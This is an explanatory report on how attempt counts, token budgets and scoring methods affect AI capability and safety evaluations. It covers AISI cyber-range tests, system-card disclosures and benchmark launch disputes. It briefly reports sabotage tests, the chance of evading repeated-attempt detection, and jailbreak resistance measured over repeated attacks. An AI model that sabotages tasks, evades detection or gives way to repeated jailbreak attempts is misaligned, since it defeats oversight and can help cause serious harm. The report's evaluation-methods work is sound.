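The two re-tests roughly agree, and Open-RS3's gain almost disappears. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that, of the models trained from this checkpoint, only DeepScaleR improved robustly across benchmarks. That may be slightly too harsh, because STILL-3's 6-point lead on AIME 2024, averaged over ten runs, is about 2.6 standard errors, although the lead shrank to 1.7 points on AIME 2025. Re-testing can also raise scores. Tu and colleagues measured 85.7% for one Nemotron model on AMC 2023, where its developers had reported 79.3%.

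Gains over plain base models held up much better. Oat-Zero, for example, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH500. That is a gain of 15.1 points over the base model, but it is still 3.5 points below Qwen's own instruction-tuned version, which scored 82.9%. On AIME 2024, Oat-Zero scored higher than the instruction-tuned model, 28.0% to 15.7%.

The number of attempts can also change which kind of training looks better. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that DeepScaleR, trained with reinforcement learning, gained 9.0 points over its starting checkpoint on AIME 2024 with one attempt, but only 0.2 with ten. S1.1-7B, fine-tuned on a stronger model's solutions, gained 5.7 points with one attempt and 13.5 with ten. The two models started from different checkpoints, so this isn't a clean test of the methods. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no consistent losses at ten attempts, which they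 take as evidence against a collapse in diversity, but many crossovers in other studies appeared only after dozens of attempts.

### Controls for a comparison

In a fair comparison, both methods start from the same checkpoint and use the same amount of training compute, with a stopping rule fixed in advance. The evaluator then tests the starting checkpoint as carefully as the trained models. Low-temperature sampling and majority voting also belong in the results table because they take little compute and need no training.

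Each method also needs several training runs. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO with a variant that shifts credit towards rarer correct solutions, using three seeds for each. On AIME, the variant's score at one attempt differed from GRPO's by −0.1, +1.0 and −0.5 points, so the better method depended on the seed. At 256 attempts, the variant led every time, by 3.4, 4.4 and 2.3 points. The main experiment used the second seed, which favoured the variant most on both scores.

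Differences between seeds are often as large as the improvements that papers report. In *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026), a new method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average from 51.6% to 53.4%, with standard deviations of 1.9 and 2.1 points across three seeds. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), changing the seed moved one measure by 1.3 to 2.8 points, while one of the tested changes moved it by −0.7 and +0.2. More evaluation runs can also shift the baseline. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) found no credible gain from GRPO for a small web agent, and its supervised baseline fell from 49.1% to 44.7% when the test used 25 seeds per task instead of five.

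When researchers credit a particular reward for a model's gains, they should include a run with random rewards. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used GRPO to train a model to choose between two options with the same average reward. The model drifted towards whichever option it already preferred, which did not happen with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm. GRPO can therefore sharpen a model even when the reward contains no useful information, and a random-reward run shows how much of the gain comes from this effect.

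The benchmark should leave room for a better method to score clearly higher. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on a benchmark's training problems scored almost as well as models trained directly on its test problems, so even a much better method could hardly score higher on those benchmarks. Models may also have memorised the problems. When Tu and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 80% of each problem's text, it still gave the right answer to 58% of MATH-500 problems, but to none from AIME 2025. At least one benchmark should therefore be newer than the models' training data, and at least one model should come from another family.

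When a model may decline to answer, the evaluator should report how often it does. Tu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 factual questions unanswered, compared with 76 for a version fine-tuned on reasoning examples. On the questions both attempted, their accuracy was nearly identical, at 17.4% and 17.5%, so the fine-tuned model would get more answers right in total just by guessing more often.

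Testing the unchanged starting checkpoint a second time, as suggested earlier for coverage claims, is also a useful control here. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), this retest reproduced much of the disagreement over which training problems count as too hard to learn, without any training.

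## Reporting many-attempt results in safety evaluations

Evaluations of dangerous capabilities test whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or developing a biological weapon. That person may have the money and weeks of time to try many times, and a way to check whether an attempt worked, so a low one-attempt score is weak reassurance.

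The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for such capabilities. According to its March 2026 paper, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI's cyber tests cost about $10 per run on average with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that price, a task on which the model succeeds once in ten runs costs about $100 per success. A model with a 15% chance of success per run has about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs.

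### Longer attempts, more answers and more attempts

An agent can also use a larger budget to work longer on each attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), an AISI study, compares these uses of compute. It tests six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks: FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (specialist questions), TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) and HealthBench (medical conversations).

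They changed the usual set-up by raising the token limit to between 5 and 30 million per run, replacing a run's earlier turns with a summary when it outgrew the model's context window, and letting the model submit up to 999 answers per run. Each model made ten runs at each task, and in five of them it was told whether each answer was correct.

| Benchmark | Token limit, usual and tested | Gain from the higher limit | Gain from resubmitting | One long attempt | Ten short attempts, same total tokens |
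|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1M, 10M | +11.7 | +6.4 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000, 5M | +11.9 | +17.3 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench | 7.3M, 10M | +1.3 | +10.4 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16M, 30M | +0.3 | +14.4 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench | 16,000, 10M | +0.3 | +14.2 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The gains are in points, averaged over the models. The two kinds of gain overlap, so they can't be added together. The FrontierMath gain is based on only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

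Raising the limit had almost no effect on HealthBench, where every model levelled off within the usual budget. It also added little on the two software benchmarks, but that comparison starts at the top of the range of published budgets. AISI's July 2026 briefing, *More compute, more capability*, reports a rise of about 25% on the same two benchmarks between 1 and 10 million tokens. These results are compatible because most of the improvement came below the budget at which McFadyen and colleagues started their comparison.

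Part of the gain from letting models resubmit answers comes from scoring many attempts. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct, even when the model had no feedback and couldn't have known which one was correct. Scoring only the first or last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. A safety report that gives "one run per task" therefore also has to give the number of answers allowed in that run and the feedback given after each one.

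In the last column, each of the ten attempts got a tenth of the tokens. Splitting the budget helped on average on all five benchmarks, but on long tasks it helped only when the budget was large. Ten short attempts began to outperform one long one at about 219,000 total tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at between 5 and 10 million on TerminalBench. Newer models gained less from splitting, and on FrontierMath the three newest did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

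McFadyen and colleagues also counted a task as within a model's reach only if at least two of five runs solved it, so a single lucky success did not count. By that measure, newer models reached more tasks on every benchmark in the analysis. A test with a small fixed token budget can miss this progress because harder tasks often need more tokens.

### Cyber tests and the logarithm of tokens

The effect of token budgets is clearest in cybersecurity. AISI and Irregular, a security lab, each reran some of their private tests with much larger token limits than usual. In the March results, AISI found that each doubling of the tokens allowed per attempt raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models tested on AISI's suite of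 short cyber exercises were still improving at the 50-million-token limit.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of 5.4 percentage points for each of about 4.6 doublings. The same 50 million tokens would also allow 25 separate attempts at 2 million each. Those attempts would solve 72% of tasks if the model had a 5% chance on every task, but only 5% if it always solved the same tasks and never any others. An evaluator would need the results for each task to distinguish these cases.

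AISI also tested models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, seven models released up to February 2026 completed up to 59% more steps with 100 million tokens than with 10 million, and their performance did not plateau. The models did much worse on a simulated industrial control system, where the most recent ones averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of 7 steps.

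According to the July briefing, AISI found that the tokens needed for a task rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of cyber task that the best models complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours of human work to 14. At the higher limit, this length also doubled faster over the past year, every 40 to 50 days instead of every 67 to 91, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can do*.

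A higher token cost doesn't necessarily make an attack unrealistic. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains that costs can rise because models are doing larger tasks or because they are using more compute relative to what a person would charge for the same task. In the first case, the model may remain cheap compared with the expert it replaces. The 80% standard is also stricter than many misuse cases require, since the example at the start of this section needed only 15% per run.

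### Three successes in ten runs

One of AISI's ranges simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released to a restricted group in April 2026, completed it in 3 of 10 runs, and a later version did so in 6 of 10, as reported in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* simulations. The estimators introduced earlier give these scores:

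| Successful runs | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.17 |

The earlier version's pass@1 of 0.30 means that a single run will probably fail. Its pass@3 of 0.71 means that someone who can start three fresh runs will probably succeed at least once. Readers could conclude that the model usually can't complete the attack if a report gave only pass@1, or that it usually can if the report gave only pass@3. The pass^3 of 0.01 shows that the earlier model was far from dependable.

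Ten runs are too few to measure any of these scores precisely. For 3 successes in 10, the 95% interval for pass@1 runs from 7% to 65%, so pass@3 could be anywhere from 19% to 96%. If two models had the same success rate, near one half, their results would still differ by at least three successes about 26% of the time, so the range result alone is weak evidence that the later version is better. Even a model that fails all ten runs could have a success rate of up to 26%.

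These scores also don't account for how a failed attempt could affect later ones. Each simulated run starts afresh, whereas a failed attack on a real network might alert its defenders and make the next attempt harder. AISI is building harder tests with active defences. Until evaluators have results from such tests, pass@3 on a range is a better estimate of the chance of at least one success in three independent attempts than in three attempts on the same defended target.

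### What developers disclose

In a 2025 review, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, compared how seven developers described their safety tests. OpenAI used pass@12 for cyber exercises, often pass@1 for tests of whether models could improve AI, and a majority vote over 32 answers for multiple-choice biology questions. Anthropic reported pass@30 for cyber exercises and pass@5 for some virology questions. The institute found no mention by Google DeepMind or Meta of parallel attempts, and no tests from the other three developers.

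A report can reasonably use different scoring methods for different evaluations, but the resulting scores aren't comparable. If a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, a majority vote can lower its score on that question, while pass@12 would be 99%. If the report scores biology by majority vote and cybersecurity by pass@12, a lower biology score doesn't show that the model is less capable in biology.

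In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for allowing only one attempt on AI research tasks. Anthropic had earlier planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, reasoning that developers could probably improve a 10% success rate easily. Stein-Perlman also reports that Google DeepMind's score on its own AI research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it with several attempts. The one-in-ten rule is still not especially strict, because a model with a 10% success rate fails all ten tries 35% of the time.

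OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), from March, states more of these choices than the 2025 review found at most companies.

| Test | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Professional-level cyber exercises | pass@12, from 16 runs |
| CVE-Bench (flaws in web applications) | pass@1, over 3 runs |
| OpenAI's own cyber range | pass if any of 16 trials succeeds |
| OpenAI-Proof Q&A (diagnosing research problems) | pass@1 |
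| CyScenarioBench, run by Irregular | 11% average success, 5 of 11 challenges solved |
| Sabotage tests, run by Apollo Research | average score 0.56, best of ten 0.74 |

OpenAI says it uses pass@1 on CVE-Bench because consistency affects cost and the chance of evading systems that look for repeated attempts. On CyScenarioBench, the model solved nearly half the tasks at least once, though its 11% average alone might suggest that it can hardly do them. Reports should therefore include both kinds of score. The account of that test gives a limit of 1,000 turns but not the number of attempts.

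Two of OpenAI's scores are harder to interpret. OpenAI describes its pass@12 as taken over "the best set of rollouts". If that means the best 12 of the 16 runs, a single success counts as a full pass, whereas the standard estimator would give 0.75. On the cyber range, a pass could reflect anywhere from one to sixteen successes. GPT-5.4 passed 11 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12, but two identical models with a 5% chance of success per trial would get different results on a scenario about half the time. Reporting the number of successes in each scenario would help readers judge how seriously to take the difference. It would also help to explain why both models failed a scenario that the older GPT-5.2-Codex had passed.

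OpenAI calls the results in the GPT-5.4 card a lower bound, because longer runs or better tools could reveal more. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote that it tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound". Maximum effort removes one limit, but extra attempts could still find more successes, so "lower bound" is the safer term. Findings of inability call for the same caution. OpenAI reported that the GPT-5.6 models could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets in its tests. How strong that finding is depends on how many attempts and tokens the models were given for each target. Sixteen failures in sixteen attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 17%.

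OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses the number of attempts as an explicit axis to measure a different property, how well a model resists users who try to get around its safety training. The model succeeds against a budget of n attempts only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n. Its success rate is therefore pass^n for the defender, and one minus that rate is pass@n for the attacker. A model that resists 99% of independent attacks would resist 100 in a row only 37% of the time. OpenAI also rates Astra at its highest level of cyber capability in the same card, so resistance to repeated attempts now has direct consequences.

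Anthropic no longer needs many attempts on some cyber benchmarks. A summary of *Section 3* of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview gives a pass@1 of 100% on 35 challenges from the public benchmark Cybench. More attempts cannot raise that score, so only harder or longer tasks can show what more compute would add. Anthropic's reports also need to state which safeguards were active. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model released in two forms. Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards, and approved organisations can apply for access to Mythos. Repeated attempts with Mythos measure the underlying capability better, because attempts with Fable also measure the safeguards.

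### Guidance on attempts and budgets

Government bodies have begun to publish advice on these settings. In March, AISI asked evaluators to disclose their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. McFadyen and colleagues also recommend disclosing the rules for resubmitting, the feedback given, and how compute was split between long and parallel attempts. They advise reporting capability over a range of budgets and comparing generations of models at matched budgets. AISI is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for its tests by checking whether a model still solves new tasks as the budget grows.

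*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes joint tests by AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia of two open models on cyber tasks. The baseline was ten attempts per task, a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The testers then treated the number of attempts and the token limit as variables, and examined how often the token limit caused failures. The methods and recommendations in these documents are not binding on developers.

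Other researchers have proposed compatible standards. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, argues that a best-of-k score with extended thinking shouldn't be plotted on the same axis as a pass@1 score at a fixed budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) limits runs by cost and records what each one spends, so the evaluator can calculate success at every smaller budget from the same runs. Budgets in money are useful in a safety report because readers can compare them with the resources of a criminal group or a government.

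### Sharpened models and open weights

Sharpening should affect how an evaluator divides a budget between more attempts and longer ones. This is an inference, because the experiments on coverage used mathematics, shopping, games and ordinary software tasks, not dangerous ones. Oh and colleagues found that post-trained models usually gain less from retries, and Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made agents better at recovering from mistakes, which requires extra turns within an attempt. If both effects carry over, a sharpened model may gain little from extra attempts but a lot from longer ones. An evaluator who only added attempts could then mistake a flat pass@k curve for the limit of the model's ability.

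The AISI results fit this account, since newer models gained less from parallel attempts, but they aren't a direct test of it. Newer models also solved more tasks to begin with, which left less room for improvement, and each parallel attempt had only a tenth of the tokens. Evaluators could test the account directly by running a starting checkpoint and its trained successor on the same cyber tasks, varying the number of attempts and the token limit separately, and publishing the number of successes on each task.

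Anthropic's reason for its ten-attempt rule also suggests using pass@k to anticipate the effects of further training. Reinforcement learning can often turn occasional successes into reliable ones. If a model solves a task 10% of the time, 81% of groups of 16 attempts will contain at least one success to reinforce. A high pass@k with a low pass@1 can therefore be a sign that further training might soon make a dangerous capability reliable. This matters especially for open-weight models, which other people can train after release.

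Developers of open models sometimes also release the base model. On the shopping tasks described earlier, the largest Gemma-4 base model solved far more within 128 attempts than its post-trained version did. If the same were true of a dangerous and easily checked task, testing only the post-trained model would understate what the release makes possible. For long attacks, the post-trained model could plausibly do better, because base models often can't use tools without a special harness and may recover poorly from mistakes. The evaluator can find out which model is more capable by testing both with suitable harnesses before release.

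### When nobody can check the answer

The case for large k depends on a reliable way to recognise success. Programs either run or fail, and an exercise on a cyber range confirms when the agent has reached its goal. McFadyen and colleagues consider feedback on correctness realistic in settings with code execution, formal proofs or tool outputs, and less so for open-ended expert reasoning. Without such feedback, a many-attempt score can mislead. The HealthBench score rose from 50% to 78% with ten short attempts because a grader credited the best one, but a patient given ten conflicting answers would have no grader to identify the best.

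Choosing the best of many attempts is also often a problem in evaluating biological risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of a test in which teams used Mythos 5.2 and expert graders judged their reports. No report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found that the model overestimated the novelty of small changes and judged the importance of technical details poorly. More attempts would produce more reports, but neither the model nor an inexperienced user could reliably choose the best one.

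Suppose a model produces a workable plan 5% of the time. Its pass@100 is 99%. But if the only reliable way to check a plan is a slow, expensive physical test, and someone can run only three, their chance of finding a workable plan is 14%. In that case, k should be the number of tests the person can run, not the number of answers the model can write.

Even an imperfect check can make it easier to find a workable plan. Suppose 5% of a model's plans would work, and an adviser accepts 90% of the workable plans and 20% of the others. Then 19% of the accepted plans will work, and a person who tests three of them has a 47% chance of at least one success. An evaluator can measure the effect of such selection more directly by giving participants many outputs, letting them choose as many as they could realistically test, and grading only those.

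## Public claims about progress in reasoning

Most people learn what a new model can do from its launch announcement, or from news stories that repeat the announcement's figures. These usually give one percentage per benchmark. The meaning of that percentage depends on how the developer obtained it, and developers have disagreed about this since the first reasoning models.

### One sample, 64 or 1,000

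OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) introduced o1, the company's first reasoning model, and reported three different scores for it on the 2024 AIME.

| How o1 answered each problem | Average score | Problems out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 74% | 11.1 |
| Most common answer among 64 samples | 83% | 12.5 |
| One of 1,000 samples, chosen by a learned scoring function | 93% | 13.9 |

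The first paragraph of OpenAI's announcement places o1 among the top 500 students in the US on this exam. That ranking is based on the score of 13.9 out of 15 (93%), and OpenAI gives no rank for the other two scores. The 93% is a valid result for a system that submits one answer per problem, because the scoring function chose each answer without an answer key. But that system generates 1,000 solutions to every problem, and someone who asks o1 once per problem can expect about 11 correct answers out of 15. The model OpenAI released that day was an earlier version, o1-preview, which averaged 44.6% with one sample, or fewer than 7 problems out of 15.

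The gain from voting varies too much between benchmarks for readers to convert a single-sample score into a voting score. Voting added 9 points to o1's score on AIME but less than a point on GPQA Diamond, a set of expert science questions. The baseline is also slightly unclear, because OpenAI's text says that the older GPT-4o solved 12% of the AIME problems, while the appendix gives 9.3% for one sample and 13.4% for the vote.

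OpenAI also trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where contest rules allowed 50 submissions per problem. The model scored 213 points, in the 49th percentile, when a selection strategy chose which 50 programs to submit. It would have averaged 156 if OpenAI had chosen them at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection strategy, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. The score rose because the model's outputs already included better programs, and the higher limit allowed more of them to be graded.

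### The Grok 3 chart

In February 2025, xAI launched Grok 3 with a chart of scores on the new AIME 2025. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) gives the figures at issue in the dispute that followed.

| Model | One attempt | Vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3-mini-high | 86.6% | missing from xAI's chart |
| Grok 3 mini | 82.0% | 90.8% |
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |

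With one attempt each, OpenAI's model ranks first and Grok 3 last. The ranking reverses if xAI's models are scored by majority vote over multiple attempts and OpenAI's model is still scored on one. ChainCatcher's *OpenAI employees publicly accused xAI's latest AI model Grok3* (2025) reported that an OpenAI employee objected to the omission of the majority-vote score for OpenAI's model. Igor Babushkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that the company had done nothing wrong and pointed to OpenAI's own past practice. Tech Edition's *Did xAI mislead the public about Grok 3’s benchmarks?* (2025) adds that Babushkin insisted the data were accurate.

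The individual numbers seem to have been accurate, but the comparison was unfair because it set a vote over 64 attempts against a single attempt. OpenAI's o1 charts had also stacked voting scores on top of single-attempt scores, but they compared OpenAI's models with one another.

The two Grok models also switch rank under voting. If a model answers a problem correctly 40% of the time and scatters its wrong answers over many values, it fails most single attempts but wins nearly every vote. The larger model may have had more problems like that, so its lead under voting doesn't mean users would find it more accurate.

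By August 2026, xAI had changed its practice. Onyx Digital Intelligence's blog post *The table was honest* describes the launch table for Grok 4.6, in which xAI listed each rival's best self-reported or public score. Rivals had the top score on seven of the ten benchmarks. Listing the best scores removes the suspicion that xAI chose weak figures for its competitors, but the figures in one row can still come from different set-ups.

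### What the 2026 launches disclose

Three documents from 2026 show how much disclosure varies: xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026); *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September announcement of that model; and Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, as summarised by Digital Applied (2026).

| Model | Attempts or voting | Effort and budget | Tools and other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 (April) | not stated | not stated | one agent unless stated; internal tools |
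| Claude Fable 5 (June) | usually an average of five trials | maximum effort | a weaker model finished some trials |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | stated only for SRE-Bench (one and four) | best score at any effort level | vary by benchmark |

Grok 4.20 can also run as several agents working together. One answer in that mode may contain many internal attempts, so a reader needs to know the mode before treating a score as pass@1. xAI mostly reports single-agent results and labels the multi-agent ones. In the model card, xAI claims state-of-the-art performance on academic benchmarks, but nearly all the results there concern safety.

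OpenAI reports "the maximum at any effort," so each score is partly luck. Standard errors on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work at a command line, were 3.5 to 4.5 points in Anthropic's launch table for Fable 5.1, according to the software company Vellum. If a model had five equally good effort settings and each score had an independent standard error of 4 points, the highest score would be 4.7 points too high on average. The real bias is probably smaller, since the settings aren't equally good and are all tested on the same problems. Choosing the effort level before testing would remove the bias.

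The harness can affect scores much more. In ARC-AGI-3, a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments by acting in them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it saves. In a harness that preserves its reasoning between requests, Astra scored 99.9% at a lower effort setting and cost $19,000 instead of $26,000.

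The Next Web (2026) reported a rise from 7.8% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 99.9% for Astra. OpenAI's footnote mentions the changed harness only for Astra. If GPT-5.6 Sol ran in the standard harness, the like-for-like gain was 55 points rather than 92. That is still a very large improvement, and OpenAI has a fair argument that the changed settings are closer to real use.

Limits can lower a baseline's score in the same way. On a test of browser vulnerabilities from the previous three months, Astra scored 39.0% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. OpenAI explains in a footnote that a 300-turn limit caused the low score, and that GPT-5.6 Sol reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits.

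Some scores combine results from two models. Anthropic's safeguards stop Fable 5 from answering certain prompts about cybersecurity, biology and other sensitive subjects. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that in independent tests the model refused some prompts, or the software passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Digital Applied notes that the switch to Opus 4.8 happened in 20.9% of trials in Anthropic's own Terminal-Bench runs.

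The same problem affects comparisons between companies. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI also noted that Fable's result excludes nine tasks that involved a fallback model. Without those results, nobody can tell whether including the tasks would widen or narrow the lead.

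Developers often don't test their rivals' models themselves. Anthropic generally takes their figures from the rivals' own publications or public leaderboards. For two benchmarks, OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra gives Fable the scores of Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. Outside testers can apply one procedure to every model. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra behind Fable 5.2 and ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60, both at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 and took 44 minutes per task at that setting, and used nearly four times the median number of output tokens.

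Scores on such an index aren't always comparable over time. OpenAI listed GPT-6 Astra at 61.2 on this one in September, but by November the same model scored about 57, presumably because the index's contents had changed.

### Solved once, usually or always

A statement that a model "solves" a problem can mean that one attempt succeeded, that most attempts succeed, or that every attempt does. The reported score can depend heavily on which is meant. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a compiled program does without its source code, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four.

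OpenAI doesn't say what share of tasks Astra would solve four times out of four, but the two published figures imply that it is between 54% and 84%. Over four attempts per task, 12% of all attempts fail, and 0.8% of tasks fail all four times. If the remaining failures were spread out at one per task, Astra would solve 54% of tasks every time. If they were concentrated at three per task, it would solve 84% every time. A customer who needs dependable results would want to know where in that range Astra falls.

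*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that Google researchers built for this kind of reliability. It uses questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 prompts form families of four closely related variants. Under the strictest score, family pass^4, a family counts only if the model answers every variant correctly on every run.

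The study tested 18 models. The top five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, and all five scored 100% on family pass@4, which requires at least one success. On family pass^4, which requires success every time, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Running each of four variants four times gives 16 answers per family. If a model had an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right, it would get all 16 right in only 61% of families. The top models did much better, so their errors must be concentrated in about a seventh of the families, where roughly one answer in five is wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the benchmark, and extra reasoning helped much less on visual tasks than on text. A user could therefore trust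 a model's answers to simple text questions more than the overall score suggests, and its answers about pictures less.

Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four runs and a failure would look absurd. This selection is reasonable for finding weak points, but a random sample of easy questions would probably produce fewer errors. It would therefore be a misreading to say that "frontier models fail one simple task in seven."

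Agents can disappoint in a similar way. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that early testers complained that the models looped unproductively and stopped before finishing a task. OpenAI believes that some of these testers missed last-minute improvements, so the complaints may not describe the final models.

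### FrontierMath and open problems

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI reports GPT-6 Astra's score as 98% in its text and 97.6% in its table, compared with 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1. These percentages match 40 and 36 correct answers out of 41. If each score came from one run, Astra missed one problem and led Fable 5.1 by four. If the models were equally good, four differences would all favour the same model one time in eight. The result is therefore much stronger evidence that the tier has become too easy than that Astra is better at mathematics.

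Epoch distinguishes a model's score on a run from the number of problems that at least one model has ever solved. The share of problems ever solved cannot fall, because it pools every model, run and budget. Astra scored 97.6%, but if it missed only one problem and another model had already solved that problem, the share ever solved would be 100%. The share would also reach 100% if ten models each solved a different tenth of a benchmark.

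Proofs of open problems are the clearest examples of a model solving something once. Alongside Astra, OpenAI released two results on prime numbers. One proves that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. The other improves a term that had not changed for more than 80 years in a bound on unusually large gaps between primes. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Kelly and colleagues note that the same generation of models still miscounts coffee mugs, yet has made formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem.

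One correct proof establishes a theorem, and nobody can dismiss it as a lucky guess, as they could a three-digit answer. But it is little evidence of how likely another attempt is to succeed. Suppose a company makes 1,000 attempts at each of 500 open problems, and every attempt has a one in 100,000 chance of success. The company should expect to solve about five problems. If it announces those five, readers may think the system can solve any open problem, when it fails on 99% of them even with 1,000 attempts at each. The company could prevent this by publishing how many problems it tried and how much computation it used, including on the failures.

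### Two overstatements

OpenAI wrote that o1's reinforcement learning "dramatically improves the model's ability to reason". In the everyday sense this is fair, because o1 was right far more often than GPT-4o on a single attempt (pass@1). But a higher pass@1 can't show that training created new reasoning abilities, although people also take it as proof of that. OpenAI's table includes a majority vote over 64 GPT-4o samples, which scored only 13.4%, but a vote doesn't measure coverage, which is whether any of the samples is correct. The announcement also doesn't identify the checkpoint from which o1's training started.

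The SRE-Bench results are somewhat better evidence of new ability. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four, so Astra's lead shrank only from 32 points to 31. Astra also solved more tasks with one attempt than the older model did with four, so most of its advantage can't come from succeeding more consistently on tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol already solved within a few tries. But four attempts are very few, and a model that fails all four on a task could still have a success rate of up to 53% on it, at 95% confidence. OpenAI also credits Astra's progress to both pre-training and reinforcement learning, and this comparison can't separate their effects.

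The claim that systems trained with reinforcement learning can do nothing new, because they only repeat what their base models already knew, overstates in the opposite direction. If 240 was the best bound anyone had, no text that Astra trained on could have contained the proof that 186 suffices. With unlimited attempts, the base model could write any finite text, so saying that it could also have written the proof is informative only if the number of attempts is stated. Nobody has published a test with a stated number of attempts for these proofs.

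The proofs don't show that reinforcement learning gave the model an ability its base model lacked. OpenAI writes that Astra "helped establish" the bound of 186, so people may also have contributed. Whether a system finds a proof also depends on its pre-training, its tools and the number of attempts. With the same help, a base model might have found the proof too, or it might have made no progress.

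### The comparison outsiders can't run

Determining whether reinforcement learning gave a frontier model new abilities or only sharpened its outputs requires testing its starting checkpoint and its final version on the same hard problems with the same large sampling budget. Outsiders can almost never do this, because companies rarely release the base models behind their best systems. Fable and Mythos have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards, so comparing them wouldn't show what training changed. Comparing a product with its predecessor doesn't help much either, because the developer may have changed every stage of training.

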